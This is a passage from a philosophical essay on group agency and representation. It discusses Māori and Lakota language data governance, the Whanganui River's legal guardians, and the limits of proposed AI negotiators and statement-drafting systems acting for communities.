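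No group agent can keep a shared practice going by itself. A language council can fund a school, sue a broadcaster and turn down a mining company, but it can't make parents speak the language at home. Irish has had state support since 1922, yet in the 2022 census almost 1.9 million people said they could speak it and only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside the education system. Similarly, a church can keep its shrine for centuries after pilgrims stop coming.

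### Groups without a voice

Most of the world's languages have no organization that represents all their speakers. On the interest theory of rights, a government could still wrong the speakers as a group, for example by closing every school that teaches in their language.

The speakers have to organise before they can act as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because if a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason together, that undertaking looks like something only an agent could do. The puzzle is less troubling if a few people start an organisation and others gradually accept it. But then the founders choose the procedure before most members have any say, and as Greta, Hugo and Iris found, the procedure can decide the outcome.

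An outsider might try to skip this stage by building an AI system to represent the speakers, using recordings, surveys and social media posts. But the system could keep acting on values the speakers no longer hold. Suppose its builders train it on interviews with 200 elders, and 30 years later most speakers have learned the language at school and mix it freely with English. The system might reject a popular radio station because the presenters don't talk like the elders.

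The system could also invent values for the community. Suppose a company wants to sell synthetic voices that speak the language, and most speakers have never thought about it. If asked for the community's position, the system would produce one anyway. Better data would not fully solve this problem, as Pettit's beach example shows. An unorganised group has no procedure for deciding, so there is no fact about what it would decide in a new situation. The system could predict what the speakers would say under a particular procedure, but someone would have to choose that procedure, and in the hilltop case two reasonable procedures give opposite answers.

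The members could make the system their spokesperson by accepting its decisions as their own. Its announcements would then settle what the group intended, as a human spokesperson's do. Until they do so, its announcements are only guesses about what the group intends, and a company that signed an agreement with it would have an agreement with the system's builders rather than with the group.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech data

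Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand. According to its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), it belongs collectively to five tribes, or *iwi*. At a meeting it held in May 2013, elders and other native speakers of Māori passed two resolutions that started its move into digital work and confirmed its purpose. It then digitised thousands of hours of archived recordings and built software that transcribes spoken Māori.

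The software needed far more speech than the elders could provide. Te Hiku Media first asked for the elders' support and then appealed to the public, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, and together they read over 200,000 phrases. They gave their recordings under a licence that includes a promise to use the data only for the benefit of Māori.

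The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku Media regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. It does not release the data openly, and it decides requests for access according to Māori custom. Any benefit from the data is supposed to return to the people it came from. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku Media's speech tools, other organisations remain the guardians of any recordings they process. The licence also describes itself as "a living license" that will change as needed. *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data* (2024) reports that users may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori data.

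Te Hiku Media can therefore grant access on conditions or refuse it. It is much closer to a group agent than to a pact, since it interprets a general purpose and applies it to requests that nobody foresaw in 2013. Its authority comes from tribal ownership, the elders' approval and each volunteer's consent. It is hard to say how far the elders' approval extends, because about 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North and the elders speak for them by custom rather than through a vote.

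It also doesn't speak for everyone who speaks Māori. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has a model that generates Māori speech. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that instead of releasing it, Keegan is discussing its guardianship with three other tribes, to which the speaker Katipa belongs. Different guardians could well make different decisions about the same language. A guardian can also control only what it holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained partly on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku Media objected that Māori had not consented.

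### The Lakota recordings

The dispute over Lakota began with elders who each agreed to help the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that spent years recording them to produce a standard dictionary and teaching materials. One of these elders, Delores Taken Alive, supported its work. Her grandson Ray Taken Alive later campaigned against the consortium because it held the copyright in materials made from the elders' speech and sold those materials. At his urging, the Standing Rock Sioux tribal council voted in 2022 to banish the consortium from tribal land (Brewer 2022, *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language*).

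The council then resolved to sue for any recordings of tribal citizens and anything the consortium had made from them, according to Schafer's *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*. The tribe sued in its own court, and the consortium asked the court to dismiss the case, according to *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, published by mctlaw, a law firm acting for the consortium.

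AI delegates could have prevented part of this dispute, because each elder's delegate might have insisted on royalties and a copy of the recordings for her family. But a delegate for one elder could not have dealt with what the recordings made possible once they were combined. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article, argues that the consortium now has significant influence over how Lakota develops, even outside Standing Rock. A standard dictionary and a set of textbooks affect which spellings and words children learn. No single elder had the authority to give that influence away, and probably none of them thought she was doing so.

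Ray Taken Alive says in *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language* that Lakota and Dakota people, led by elders, must control the data and the direction of the language's revival. But it's not clear which body would exercise that control. The elected Standing Rock council can decide who may work on its reservation. Lakota speakers also live on other reservations with their own governments, and the council has no authority to give up those speakers' claims or make decisions about the language for them.

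### The guardians of the Whanganui River

New Zealand's parliament created a different kind of representative in 2017 with an act that made the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. The act settled a dispute that the Whanganui tribes had pursued since the 1870s. Two guardians, together called Te Pou Tupua, speak for the river. The tribes nominate one and the government the other.

The guardians must act in the river's interests and uphold four values listed in the act, one of which describes the river as an indivisible whole from the mountains to the sea. They do not represent the tribes, who have their own organisation to bargain for them. This arrangement suits people who believe a place matters whether or not anyone benefits from it, because it separates what is good for the river from what its people would accept. The guardians still have to work out what is good for a river,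 and the act requires them to report to the tribes.

The government transferred its parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, whose guardians can consent to particular uses of those parts but cannot sell them. The act also left existing private rights in place, including permission for a power company to divert water from the river's upper reaches. So the guardians' veto is narrower than the phrase "legal person" might suggest.

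| Representative | Who authorised it | What it may agree to | What it may not give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Five tribes, their elders and the volunteers who recorded phrases | Access to data and tools, on conditions | Ownership of the data, which it does not claim |
| Lakota Language Consortium | Individual elders, for their own recordings | Use of the materials in which it holds copyright | Any tribe's claims |
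| Standing Rock council | The reservation's voters | Work on its reservation | Other Lakota communities' claims |
| Whanganui guardians | Parliament, after a settlement with the tribes | Particular uses of the riverbed | The riverbed itself |

The two guardianships clearly limit what the representative may trade. The consortium had permission from many individuals, but trouble began because nobody had settled what those permissions together authorized.

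### AI negotiators that work from values

Several researchers want AI systems to take on parts of this work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that negotiating agents should use structured descriptions of people's values and the norms they share, rather than lists of preferences. A preference records that Greta would rather have no mast than a mast, but not whether this reflects a lasting value, a passing mood or pressure from her neighbours.

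Under their proposal, two agents could make value-based commitments to each other. The hilltop community's agent might commit to allowing only work that families visiting their dead would not see or hear. That would cover the mast, the goats and the footpath without a separate clause for each, which would solve part of the problem that made the speakers' promises fail. Edelman and colleagues have not built such negotiators, and they list as an open question how to stop an agent from claiming principles it doesn't have. They have also proposed, but not built, AI representatives that would negotiate for whole populations when decisions are needed too quickly for a vote.

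One of the methods they recommend, Moral Graph Elicitation, already exists. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well. Some people began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, on reflection, said they wanted the girl to be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combines these judgements into a network and picks out the values that people think wisest. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

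This is good evidence that people will accept a group result they did not choose. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk, and they had nothing to lose in a bargain. The method might also misrepresent believers, because it deliberately filters out slogans and blanket rules to get at the considerations behind them. For someone who believes that God forbids building on the hilltop, the rule itself may be what matters. If the interviewer turned it into a concern for "connection to faith", the community's agent might agree to the building in exchange for a nicer chapel.

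In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to resolve conflicts between values. Two copies of the model received opposing characters, such as one who wanted to cut costs and one who wanted the highest quality. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a solution to a dilemma. Another model scored the solution, and the first copy learned from the score. After training on 1,100 invented dilemmas, the model resolved conflicts much better and kept its general abilities.

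The characters were also invented, so the model did not represent anyone. The scoring is a bigger worry for shared goods, because a negotiation that ended without agreement earned zero. That teaches a model to find compromises, which is useful when two colleagues disagree about a budget, but a representative of the Sioux would need to be able to refuse a deal and leave the Black Hills money where it is.

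### Stewards and statement writers

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed AI stewards that would each belong to a single community and look after it by that community's own standards. Tang calls them *kami*, after the Japanese word for spirits, many of which belong to a particular place such as a river or a grove. A steward would not aim to spread beyond its community, and would shut down when the community no longer needed it. The proposal is a sensible response to the danger of frozen values, provided that members can correct the steward easily and often.

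The stewards are a design, and the practical experience behind them comes mostly from assemblies of people. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and brought 447 people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements. They talked in groups of about ten, and software helped run and summarise the discussions. The government drew on their proposals for a new law. The participants made the judgements themselves and elected politicians passed the law, so the assembly did not test whether a community could leave such decisions to a steward.

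Systems that draft statements for groups have had more testing. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind described one called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In trials with thousands of people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

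A related line of research, generative social choice, uses language models to estimate what people would think of statements they have never seen. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use these estimates to respond quickly to new events. They also warn that a representative which extrapolates from people's past preferences is not accountable to those people, and that the method assumes their preferences will stay the same.

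Neither kind of system is a group agent, because neither has goals or acts on what it writes. They can also run into the discursive dilemma. Suppose Greta, Hugo and Iris used a statement writer once for each question. It could draft one statement saying the hilltop is sacred, another saying the mast would harm it and a third welcoming the lease, and each could win two members' support. To become the community's voice, the system would need a record of its earlier statements, a way to detect when a new one contradicts them, and the members' agreement on who resolves the contradiction.

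Someone also has to be responsible for the agreements the system signs. List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they can act as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else. The Whanganui tribes can question two named guardians about a decision they dislike. Before an AI steward agreed to anything, its community would need to know whom to question about its decisions.
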